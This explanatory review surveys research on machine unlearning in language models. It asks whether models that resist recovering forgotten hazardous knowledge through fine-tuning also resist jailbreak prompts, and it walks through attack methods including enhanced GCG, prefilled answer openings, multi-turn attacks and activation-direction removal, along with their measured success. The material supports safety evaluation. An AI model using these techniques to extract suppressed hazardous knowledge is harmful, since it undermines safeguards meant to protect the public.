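# Do unlearned language models that resist relearning also resist jailbreaks?

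## What unlearning, relearning and jailbreaking are, and what a correlation between them would mean

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge or ability and keeps the rest. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn a lot from their training text that somebody may later want removed, such as personal data, copyrighted passages and knowledge useful for building weapons. Deleting the documents and retraining from scratch would be the most reliable remedy, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request. Developers instead adjust the trained model and hope the result is close to what retraining would have produced.

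Unlearning often doesn't last. Knowledge that seemed lost can return after brief further training on related text (relearning) or when somebody finds the right prompt (jailbreaking). Anyone who has to test a model before release has a practical reason to ask whether a model that resists one also resists the other. The two tests require different access to the model. When a company offers its model only through a chat window, users can prompt it but not retrain it, so jailbreaking is a much greater risk than relearning.

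Unlearning attracted early interest partly because people hoped it would make jailbreaks pointless. Refusal training, the usual safeguard, teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the harmful knowledge in place, where a jailbreak can still reach it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an unlearned model would lack the knowledge even if a jailbreak succeeded. They tested this on only two questions, one on biosecurity and one on cybersecurity, by running an automated search for a prompt that would make Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, answer correctly. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but still produced gibberish on the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. Two questions are weak evidence, and the gibberish is ambiguous because the knowledge may be gone or the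 model may no longer be able to write about the subject at all.

### The unlearning objective and the main methods

Most methods start from two collections of text. The forget set, $D_f$, holds the data whose influence should go. The retain set, $D_r$, stands for everything the model should still do well. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the task as a single minimisation over the model's weights $\theta$:

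$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly, by the method's own measure, on the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still behaves as before on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss. If $\lambda$ is too small, the model loses its ability to write along with its knowledge of the unwanted topic, which is called over-forgetting.

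For hazardous biology, the forget set usually consists of scientific papers and the retain set of Wikipedia text. Recent work such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this combination. Li and colleagues had also collected a retain set of ordinary biology, but they got better results with the less related Wikipedia text, because training on ordinary biology brought back some of the unlearned knowledge. Relearning was therefore a problem during unlearning before anyone used it to attack unlearned models.

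Fan and colleagues sort the methods into families according to what the forget loss measures. One family works on the model's outputs and pushes its predictions on the forget set away from those of the original. The crudest version, gradient ascent, simply runs training backwards, so that the forget text becomes ever less probable; this has no natural stopping point and tends to wreck the model. GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight. NPO (negative preference optimisation) changes the loss itself. If $r$ is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, the NPO loss comes to

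$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the forget set, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start $r = 1$ and the loss pushes the probability down about as hard as gradient ascent would. As $r$ approaches zero the push fades out, so the method brakes by itself.

A second family of methods changes the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading a text and producing the next word. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced, trains the model to move its activations at a chosen layer close to a fixed random vector on forget-set text, while keeping them unchanged on the retain set. An early version lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the group's biology questions, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. RR (representation rerouting) is similar,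 but penalises similarity to the original activations instead of distance from a random target. LAT and TAR add a defence to such methods. LAT trains the model under worst-case disturbances of its activations, and TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to resist them. Output-based methods also have defences, including SAM, which keeps the loss low under small changes to the weights.

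The remaining family of methods trains the model to give a specific response in place of the forgotten answer. The simplest method trains it to reply "I don't know". ELM trains it to match the answers the original model gives when instructed to write as a novice in the subject.

### Relearning

Relearning starts from the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that undoes the forgetting:

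$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \ell(\theta_u + \delta;\, D')$$

Here $\ell$ is the standard next-word prediction loss, and $D'$ is a small part of the forget set or text similar to it. In practice, the attacker fine-tunes the model on $D'$ for a limited number of steps, called the attack's budget. The attacker needs the weights, or at least access to a service that fine-tunes the model on uploaded data.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of the relearning attack. Earlier experiments often fine-tuned models on text that contained answers to the test questions, so a model that then passed the test may have learned the material afresh rather than recovered it. Hu and colleagues therefore required that the fine-tuning text, $D'$, not be enough on its own to answer any of the test questions. Their attacker has only a skewed sample of the forget set or some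 loosely related public text, and has no access to the original model.

For hazardous knowledge, the researchers picked 15 test questions, found public articles on the surrounding subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from those articles. They then asked the models 70 questions without answer options, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after fine-tuning on the background paragraphs, which was close to the level before unlearning. In a variant where unlearning changed only a small add-on set of weights, Zephyr-7B's grade fell from 5.92 to 1 after unlearning with NPO and rose to 5.08 after fine-tuning. An attacker would not need to know the unlearning method, since plain fine-tuning worked whichever forget loss the developer had used.

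A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests why. They made a model memorise long strings of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the strings until the model no longer produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on fragments that ended at "Anthony". The model produced "Anthony Mark" again, even though "Mark" appeared nowhere in the new training text. When the original data contained the pair seven times, 17 steps of relearning restored it every time. With three repetitions the rate was 23%, and with one it was zero. They think unlearning had made each name improbable but left the association between them intact.

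The forgotten content was harder to recover the longer the original unlearning had run. After relearning, a model unlearned with RMU again picked correct options on multiple-choice questions, but the researchers could not get it to complete sentences with the forgotten content.

Researchers also disagree about which text counts as "close to" the forget set. BLUR, a follow-up benchmark by several of the same researchers, concluded that text on the same topic restores the most. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that BLUR's on-topic collections were larger and so got more training steps. When every collection got the same number of steps and the best score during training was recorded, most of the advantage disappeared. The paper also tested models that had to forget the full names of invented authors. Questions of the same form about *other* authors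 brought the names back more readily than different questions about the same authors. A relearning score therefore depends on the text used and the number of training steps, so two studies that both report "relearning" may have run attacks of very different strength. The difference is even greater between in-domain relearning and out-of-domain fine-tuning, where the new data (arithmetic problems, say) is unrelated to the forget set.

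### Jailbreaking

In a jailbreak the weights stay fixed and the search runs over text. For a question $q$ the attacker looks for an additional prompt $p$ that makes the unlearned model answer correctly:

$$\max_{p}\;\; S(\theta_u;\, p, q)$$

where $S$ scores the answer. People can write such prompts by hand, and another language model can propose and refine them. Both approaches need only the ability to send messages and read replies. The stronger automated searches, of which GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is the best known, use the model's gradients to decide which words to swap. That requires the weights during the search, although anyone can type in the finished prompt afterwards.

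On multiple-choice tests, an optimised prompt might push the model towards one letter without recovering any knowledge. To guard against this, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) optimises each prompt to work across all questions, using 64 questions set aside for the purpose. The paper also stresses that a failed search proves little, because there are more strings of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that a tester finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that exists. For that reason, the paper recommends also testing with "model tampering attacks", which are any attacks that alter weights or internal activations, including relearning.

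### Why the two might go together

The word "obfuscating" in the title of Hu and colleagues' paper suggests a simple reason to expect a link. Unlearning may only hide knowledge, so that the weights still encode it but ordinary questions no longer elicit it. Relearning might then restore access through a small change to the weights, and a jailbreak might do so through an unusual prompt. If the knowledge is gone, neither can recover it. On this explanation, models would differ mainly in how much of the knowledge they still contain, so those that relearn it easily would also tend to be easy to jailbreak. Later experiments test this explanation more directly.

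Even if it is right, the correlation could be weak. Changing a model's weights can produce outputs that no prompt can, so a model may hold knowledge that only fine-tuning will bring out. Over-forgetting also complicates the comparison. A model that can no longer form sentences will resist any prompt, whatever knowledge it still contains, but fine-tuning may restore both its fluency and its knowledge. Hu and colleagues did not combine the two attacks; they used the same prompts before and after relearning.

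### Measuring recovery

Most comparisons use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark by Li and colleagues, which contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge closely related to hazardous information without revealing that information. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability, so random guessing scores 0.25 on average. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to assist misuse, but they don't take a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows.

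Post-attack accuracy is a model's score on the forget topic after an attack, and a lower score means the model is more robust. The recovery gap is post-attack accuracy minus the score before the attack. The figures below are invented, and all three models come from one original that scored 0.65 on the forget topic.

| Invented model | Before attack | After jailbreak | After relearning | Jailbreak gap | Relearning gap |
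|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Model C looks the most robust because it has the smallest gaps. But unlearning removed the least knowledge from it, and after a jailbreak it shows more knowledge than either of the other models.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that relearning and jailbreaking are "related" can mean at least four things, each needing its own data.

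The weakest claim is that both attacks work on the same model. An experimenter can show this with one model by measuring accuracy before and after each attack, as long as the rise is larger than sampling error would explain. On a test of a thousand questions, a score near 0.40 has a sampling error of about 0.015, so model C's jailbreak gap of 0.02 could be noise.

A correlation would mean that models rank similarly in their resistance to relearning and jailbreaking. Showing this requires a set of models, preferably produced by different kinds of unlearning methods, all tested with the same attacks at the same budget.

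A third claim is that a defence against one attack also helps against the other. The right test is to apply the same unlearning method with and without the defence, then run both attacks on each version. The invented table can't test this claim because no two rows differ only by an added defence. A strong correlation wouldn't prove it either. Resistance to the two attacks might correlate across models because some methods erase more than others, even if a defence built only to slow down fine-tuning does nothing against prompts.

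Finally, one attack may recover at least as much as the other. This compares the attacks within each model, so it can hold even if their results are uncorrelated across models. In the table, relearning recovers more than jailbreaking in every row, so a tester who ran only the relearning attack would have a safe upper estimate of what these jailbreaks recover, but could not reliably tell which model they would affect most. Che and colleagues argue both that tampering and prompt attacks are correlated and that fine-tuning is more powerful than prompt attacks, and they plot the evidence for each claim separately.

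### Reading a correlation across a few models

Each model can be plotted as a point, with its result under one attack on the horizontal axis and its result under the other on the vertical axis. Pearson's correlation measures how closely these points fall along a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's correlation is calculated the same way but uses ranks instead of values, so it measures only how well the order of the models under one attack matches their order under the other. A single extreme model can change Pearson's correlation a lot, but it affects Spearman's less.

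The choice of what to correlate can matter more than the choice of formula. For the recovery gaps in the table, Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is 0.76. For post-attack accuracy on the same three models, Spearman's is −0.5 and Pearson's is −0.14. The results differ partly because both gaps subtract the same starting score, so a model that starts high, like C, tends to have two small gaps regardless of the attacks. Post-attack accuracy has the opposite weakness, because models that unlearned very little will score high under every attack, which can produce a correlation that has little to do with robustness.

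A correlation is unreliable when it is based on few models. Three models will rank in the same order under two unrelated attacks one time in six. With twelve models and a measured Pearson correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87, and with eight models it runs from −0.18 to 0.92. Even these intervals overstate the precision, because they assume that the models are independent. Of the twelve methods that Fan and colleagues compare, several are variations on RMU or NPO. Che and colleagues have 65 unlearned models, but these are eight snapshots from each of eight methods plus one public model, and snapshots from the same training run resemble each other.

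Che and colleagues also weight their correlations by an unlearning score. The score is the fall in WMDP accuracy minus the loss of general ability, all divided by the largest possible fall, so an ideal model scores 1 and the original model scores 0. The best RR model scores 0.96 and the best TAR model 0.09, which gives RR about ten times the weight. TAR's low weight is justified because the model could barely write fluently. But it was also the only one of the eight selected models to stay below 0.5 on WMDP after the strongest tampering attack, so the weighting almost excludes the model that looked most robust.

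## The first studies that ran both attacks on the same models

When developers first proposed unlearning as a stronger safeguard than refusal training, relearning and jailbreaking seemed largely unrelated. Li and colleagues had tried to recover the knowledge from their unlearned model with a prompt search and with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from a model's internal activations. Both failed. But as Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the whole forget set brought the knowledge back. That mattered less for the use Li and colleagues had in mind, in which a company keeps its weights private and unlearns the model before serving it, if necessary after a customer has fine-tuned it.

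That evidence suggested that a model could be almost immune to jailbreak prompts and still be easy to retrain. During 2024, three groups ran both attacks on the same models and found that the apparent immunity to prompts was largely due to weak attacks.

### A model that forgot Harry Potter

The first model tested with both attacks came from *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on text about the Harry Potter books in which generic wording replaced the names and details. The fine-tuned model completed a sentence about Harry's two best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon".

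*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this model in eight ways. Four tests tried to recover the knowledge, using translated prompts, jailbreak prompts, background about the books placed in the prompt, and fine-tuning. The other four covered trivia questions, knowledge readable from the activations, damage to neighbouring subjects, and a comparison with the original model when told to act ignorant. The main measure was Familiarity, devised by Eldan and Russinovich, in which the model continues a passage about Harry Potter and GPT-4 grades the continuation. A continuation scores 1 if it contains names or details unique to the books, 0.2 if it contains only typical themes such as wizards, and 0 otherwise. The unlearned model averaged 0.09, which was 77% below the original and implies that the original scored about 0.39.

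For the jailbreak test, Lynch and colleagues wrote two prompts modelled on ones that had worked against Llama-2. One gave the model an expert role and the other made a sentimental appeal. The prompts raised Familiarity only modestly. For relearning, they fine-tuned the model on excerpts from the first three books, using either 800 sentences (about 1% of the series) or 8,000 (about 10%). After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to the original's score, with a recovery gap of roughly 0.3. Some of this recovery may be new learning, since a tenth of the books contains many of the names that raise the Familiarity score. The original model stayed ahead of the unlearned one when they gave it the same training.

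Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give exact jailbreak figures for their own retrained version of the Harry Potter model. Its Familiarity was 0.044 with ordinary prompts and 0.059 with jailbreak prompts, compared with 0.533 for the original model. The increase is tiny but probably real, since it is a little over twice its standard error. They ran their relearning attack on other models, which had unlearned biology and cybersecurity, so the results don't show whether the same model resists both attacks.

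The results depended on the measure at least as much as on the attack. Before any attack, the unlearned model in Lynch and colleagues' study did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia about the books and only slightly worse on questions with two options, so by the trivia measure there was hardly anything to recover. Unlearning had taught the model to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary, which raises a model's Familiarity score but isn't needed to pick option A or B.

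Relearning recovered far more than jailbreaking on this model, but two hand-written prompts are a weaker attack than training on thousands of sentences.

### Why the first prompt searches failed

Li and colleagues had used GCG, the automated search described earlier, which is much stronger than a pair of hand-written prompts. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) explains why it got nowhere against RMU. On forget-set text, the activations at RMU's chosen layer come out as approximately

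$$c\,\mathbf{u} + \epsilon$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is RMU's fixed random vector, $c$ sets its size and $\epsilon$ is a small remainder. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same input whatever the words of the prompt were. The gradient that guides GCG, which measures how the output would change if the words changed, is then close to zero. The paper presents this as a reason for RMU's robustness. Łucki and colleagues draw the opposite lesson and warn that methods of this kind can look misleadingly good under GCG. Their reading seems the better one, because a search without a usable gradient would fail whether or not the model still held the knowledge.

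They built a modified search, enhanced GCG, to get around the problem. It places the added text before the question to keep the model from detecting the hazardous topic, and it uses the original model's activations as a guide. They optimised the text on six questions and then tested it on the whole biology part of WMDP. Accuracy for the RMU model rose from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Another attack on RMU inserted stray characters into the questions. Placing them at random changed little, but when the model's activations guided the placement, the RMU model's accuracy came within 2.2 percentage points of the original model's on the same altered questions.

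The prefixes that best restored multiple-choice accuracy didn't always restore the ability to write coherently, and with those that did restore conversation, the model often gave confident wrong answers. Finding a prefix also requires both the unlearned model's weights and a copy of the original model. An attacker without the original could make a substitute by fine-tuning the unlearned model, but then the jailbreak would depend on relearning.

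Even the improved search gives inconsistent results. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that enhanced GCG took an RMU model's biology accuracy from 28.0% to 27.4%, recovering nothing, but raised the accuracy of a variant called Adaptive RMU from 29.4% to 41.3%. Deleting selected weights, however, brought the first model to 53.9%, almost exactly what Łucki and colleagues got with that attack (54.0%). Łucki and colleagues also found prefixes whose effect depended on whether the question had chat formatting, with differences of up to 20 points. A single jailbreak score is therefore a noisy measurement, and this noise would make any real correlation with relearning look weaker.

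### What each attack recovered

Łucki and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They compared three ways of protecting Zephyr-7B. They used the public RMU model and trained their own NPO models with an added retain loss. They also trained refusal models with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which teaches a model to prefer one kind of answer over another, in this case a refusal over the correct answer. The refusal models let them check whether unlearning offers more protection than the safeguard it was meant to improve on. These models are scored on WMDP in the usual way, even on questions they would have refused in conversation.

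The table gives accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions in per cent, with the recovery gap in brackets.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Enhanced GCG (prompt) | 53.9 (+24.0) | 46.0 (+16.5) | 49.0 (+21.1) |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 (+32.5) | 47.4 (+17.9) | 57.3 (+29.4) |
| Fine-tuning, 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 (+31.7) | 52.7 (+23.2) | 57.0 (+29.1) |
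| Removing activation directions | 64.7 (+34.8) | 45.1 (+15.6) | 50.7 (+22.8) |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 (+24.1) | 40.4 (+10.9) | 50.4 (+22.5) |
| Reading answers from inner layers | 31.8 (+1.9) | 38.6 (+9.1) | 48.2 (+20.3) |

Łucki and colleagues removed directions by comparing the average activations of the original and protected models at each layer, then subtracting the difference while the model was running. This returned RMU to the original model's level without changing the weights, even when done only at the three layers RMU had altered. When they estimated the directions without the original model, RMU reached only 52.5% to 54.6%.

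Both prompts and fine-tuning recovered knowledge from all three models, by margins far larger than sampling error. RMU was the leading method for unlearning hazardous knowledge at the time, but every attack except the last recovered more from it than from the refusal model. NPO resisted better than RMU in most of these tests. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, but it also lost more general ability, scoring 52.1% on MMLU, compared with 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original model.

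The ten retain-set examples come from a separate collection from the hazardous knowledge, and Łucki and colleagues call them unrelated to it. But the collection covers general biology, and Li and colleagues had already found that training on it revived unlearned knowledge. The result therefore falls somewhere between in-domain relearning and out-of-domain fine-tuning.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, ran a cleaner test with text from the general web. They applied it to RMU and to another unlearning method, LLMU, and biology accuracy returned to about the original level, in most cases within 100 training steps. Simple prompting techniques also got past the unlearning on both methods, though Łucki and colleagues describe the amount recovered as moderate. (Other researchers took up hand-written prompts again in 2025.)

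These results showed that current unlearning does not put knowledge beyond the reach of a jailbreak, and later work has not overturned that finding. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature up to mid-2026 and found no method that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They think suppressing the model's outputs is enough against casual prompting but not against someone who searches systematically.

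### Whether the methods rank in the same order

In the biology table, enhanced GCG and both kinds of fine-tuning rank the models in the same order, with RMU the most vulnerable, then the refusal model, then NPO. The order changed when Łucki and colleagues repeated the tests with chat formatting and on 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so the biology results only hint at a correlation. In the next table, each cell lists the models from highest to lowest accuracy, and fine-tuning uses five forget-set examples.

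| Questions | Before attack | After enhanced GCG | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, plain | RMU 29.9, NPO 29.5, DPO 27.9 | RMU 53.9, DPO 49.0, NPO 46.0 | RMU 62.4, DPO 57.3, NPO 47.4 |
| Biology, chat format | NPO 32.5, RMU 31.7, DPO 30.0 | RMU 51.4, NPO 49.4, DPO 47.8 | DPO 60.7, RMU 60.3, NPO 47.6 |
| Cybersecurity, plain | DPO 33.5, NPO 32.7, RMU 27.7 | NPO 37.0, DPO 36.7, RMU 35.3 | RMU 41.7, NPO 40.0, DPO 40.0 |
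| Cybersecurity, chat format | DPO 34.6, NPO 31.1, RMU 28.9 | DPO 36.7, NPO 36.0, RMU 33.0 | NPO 40.5, RMU 40.4, DPO 39.4 |

With chat formatting, the refusal model is the most vulnerable of the three to fine-tuning on biology and the least vulnerable to prompts. On plain cybersecurity questions, RMU holds up worst after fine-tuning and best after the prompt attack. Spearman's correlation between the two post-attack columns is 1, −0.5, about −0.87 and −0.5 in rows one to four.

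Using recovery gaps instead of post-attack accuracy changes the four correlations to 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The third row changes most, because subtracting the starting score changes the sign of the correlation, as in the invented example. RMU began about five points below the other two on cybersecurity, so it has the largest gap under both attacks even though it finishes lowest after enhanced GCG.

Neither answer deserves much trust. The sampling error on the cybersecurity test is about 1.1 points per score, and many of the differences in its two rows are no larger than that. Łucki and colleagues call the cybersecurity results more volatile, because the original model scored only 42.6% there and unlearning had less to remove. The four rows also cover only five altered models, not twelve, because NPO and DPO each had a separate model for each subject, while one RMU model served for both. Lynch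 and colleagues tested one altered model, and Doshi and Stickland tested two methods. None of these studies had enough models to test for a correlation.

The attacks also differed in strength from model to model. Some of the changes in enhanced GCG were made only for RMU, which may partly explain why RMU looks so vulnerable to it on biology. RMU was also fine-tuned on ordinary documents, while the other two models were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. Adapting the attack to each model makes sense when the aim is to show that a defence can fail, but ranking the models requires using the same attack on all of them.

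There is no obvious way to match the budgets of the two attacks either. Fine-tuning on five examples, each used three times, takes 15 training updates, while enhanced GCG searches over added text at least 100 tokens long. Fine-tuning would be expected to recover at least as much as a prompt, but it can recover less when it is this brief. With chat formatting, enhanced GCG recovered slightly more from NPO on biology than fine-tuning on five examples did (49.4% against 47.6%). With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three kinds of model recovered fully, so the relearning test no longer separates them at that budget.

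## Defences built against one attack and tested with the other

RMU, NPO and a refusal model differ in many ways, so even identical rankings under the two attacks wouldn't show the cause. Better evidence comes from adding a defence against one attack to an otherwise unchanged method, then running the other attack. If a defence that addresses only changes to the weights also stops jailbreak prompts, the two weaknesses probably have a common cause. If it doesn't, they may be separate problems that happen to occur together in some methods.

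Testing a defence with an attack it wasn't built for can still give misleading results. The defended model may look robust because it has forgotten more than intended. A jailbreak tuned to the undefended model may also fail on the defended one only because nobody retuned it.

### From weights to prompts

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, ran an experiment of this kind with SAM. (Their study is separate from the comparison of twelve methods by Fan, Wang and colleagues.) They treat unlearning as a contest. The attacker may add a change $\delta$ to the weights, of length at most $\rho$, and picks the change that undoes the most forgetting. The developer looks for weights at which the forget loss stays low even then:

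$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Solving the inner problem exactly would mean running a full attack at every training step. When $\rho$ is small, though, the forget loss is nearly a straight line in $\delta$. With $g$ for the gradient of the forget loss at the current weights,

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\delta^{\top}g$$

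The right-hand side is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as $g$ and has the full permitted length, so the worst change is

$$\delta^{*}=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Putting this back into the approximation gives

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta^{*})\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\frac{g^{\top}g}{\|g\|_2}=\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|g\|_2$$

Training against the worst small change therefore amounts to ordinary unlearning plus a penalty on the steepness of the forget loss. The gradient of this penalty contains second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope changes, so SAM is related to methods that penalise curvature. In practice, the program doesn't compute these derivatives. At each step it finds $g$, moves the weights by $\delta^{*}$, computes the gradient at that point, and applies it to the original weights.

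The derivation assumes that the attacker maximises the forget loss, while a real attacker minimises the ordinary next-word loss on some text. It also covers only changes that move the weights a distance of at most $\rho$, which Fan, Jia and colleagues set to 0.01. If one fine-tuning step changes each of seven billion weights by 0.00001, the weights as a whole move a distance of about 0.8. SAM may still make relearning slower, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this for realistic amounts of fine-tuning, and it doesn't cover attacks that use prompts.

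Fan, Jia and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, which replaces the worst change with random ones and minimises the average forget loss over them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\left[\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\right]$$

They estimated this average from three random changes at a time. A further variant averages the weights from several points in the unlearning run.

They made Zephyr-7B unlearn biology and then fine-tuned it on a few samples from the forget set, averaging results over five random draws of the samples. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, except in the MMLU column, which shows general knowledge before any attack.

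| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 samples, one pass | 60 samples, one pass | 20 samples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO + SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO + randomised smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |
| GradDiff | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| GradDiff + SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
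| RMU + SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

The versions of NPO start from the same accuracy, so recovery gaps and post-attack accuracy lead to the same conclusion. With 20 samples and one pass, SAM cuts NPO's recovery gap from 17 points to 4, but with 60 samples it cuts the gap only from 37 to 29. SAM slows relearning, but an attacker can overcome much of the protection with a modest amount of extra training. RMU gains little from SAM, and Fan, Jia and colleagues think this is because RMU changes only three layers while the attacker can retrain all 32.

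The effect also depends on SAM's strength, $\rho$, as expected if SAM causes it. On MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, the same researchers trained a model to unlearn the Harry Potter books, then measured how closely it continued passages word for word, on a scale from 0 to 100. After relearning, the score was 67.5 for plain NPO, 70.9 with SAM at $\rho=0.001$, 58.4 at 0.01 and 53.0 at 0.1. The largest $\rho$ also reduced general ability the most. SAM also kept its advantage when they fine-tuned the biology model on unrelated data such as news articles and arithmetic problems.

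For the jailbreak they used enhanced GCG, the search that Łucki and colleagues built to get past RMU. They report that NPO with SAM and NPO with randomised smoothing lost none of their unlearning, which implies an accuracy of about 26%. Plain NPO lost a significant part of it, as it did when Łucki and colleagues ran the same kind of attack.

At face value, a defence against weight changes stopped these prompts completely, and worked better against them than against relearning. Randomised smoothing makes it harder to argue that resistance to the two attacks has a common source. After three passes of relearning, its accuracy was 58%, far closer to plain NPO's 63% than to SAM's 41%, yet it resisted the jailbreak as fully as SAM did. So these models can resist the prompts without strongly resisting relearning.

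In the examples that Fan, Jia and colleagues print, they put the same added text in front of the questions for the original model, the NPO model and the NPO model with SAM. They don't say which model they optimised the text on. If it was plain NPO, the attack's failure on the SAM model may show only that the text doesn't carry over from one model to another. A fair test would search for new text against each model.

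### Do the first few tokens explain it?

Fan, Jia and colleagues suggest that smoothing blocks jailbreaks because it changes the start of the model's reply. They measured the KL divergence between the unlearned model and the original at each token while both were under attack. KL divergence is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. For plain NPO, the divergence was small on the first few tokens, so the jailbroken model began its answer much as the original would. With smoothing, the divergence on those tokens was much larger.

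They liken this to "shallow alignment", a weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues described in 2025. In shallow alignment, safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer, so the rest is unprotected once an attacker gets past the opening refusal. The NPO model shows the reverse pattern, because unlearning changed the first few tokens least.

The evidence is also partly circular. A WMDP score depends only on the probabilities of the answer letters, and the letter comes at the start of the reply. If the jailbreak fails to restore the score, the model's first-token probabilities must still differ from the original model's on many questions, so finding a large divergence at the first token adds little evidence beyond the score itself.

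A large divergence doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, since gibberish also differs from a normal answer. In one of the two printed examples, the model with SAM outputs a row of repeated n's both with and without the attack. Plain NPO also produces broken output on that question, but it can form sentences again under the jailbreak. Adding SAM lowers NPO's MMLU score by only two points, so it isn't simply destroying the model. But both versions score about 15 points below the original model, and on forget-set questions both seem to lose the ability to write coherently as well as the knowledge.

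A better test would let the attacker supply the opening of the answer. If smoothing protects only the first few tokens, its advantage should then disappear. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*. One of their attacks gave the model the first 15 or 20 tokens of a real answer. They also used a multi-turn attack, which approaches the request gradually over a conversation, and AutoDAN, an automated search for readable jailbreak prompts. The right-hand columns give the percentage of replies that another language model judged harmful.

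| Model | Biology accuracy | MMLU | Opening supplied (15 / 20 tokens) | Multi-turn | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.9 | 41.8 | 38.2 / 38.6 | 24.2 | 17.8 |
| NPO, no retain loss | 24.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 / 29.5 | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 35.6 | 32.1 | 40.0 / 40.4 | 32.6 | 10.2 |
| NPO + SAM | 34.4 | 27.9 | 32.5 / 30.7 | 24.1 | 0.6 |

The method of Fan, Jia and colleagues includes a retain loss, so the third row is the right comparison for SAM. SAM's advantage is 7.5 and 9.7 points when the attacker supplies the opening, 8.5 points in the multi-turn attack and 9.6 points against AutoDAN. The advantage is about the same whether or not the attacker controls the first tokens, which counts against the explanation. The test is less direct than it could be, because Yan and colleagues describe placing the supplied opening before the user's question instead of at the start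 of the model's reply.

The same table weakens the claim that SAM makes a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Under the multi-turn attack, the model with SAM gave harmful replies about as often as the original (24.1% against 24.2%). On a second model, Ministral-8B, SAM did not clearly help. With a supplied opening, the SAM model's rates of harmful replies were 20.0% and 22.1%, compared with 17.9% and 17.5% for NPO with a retain loss, even though that NPO model had kept most of its biology knowledge (48.8%, down from 55.2%). These rates evidently reflect willingness to answer at least as much as knowledge. Many of the requests came from general collections of harmful prompts and were unrelated to the unlearned topic.

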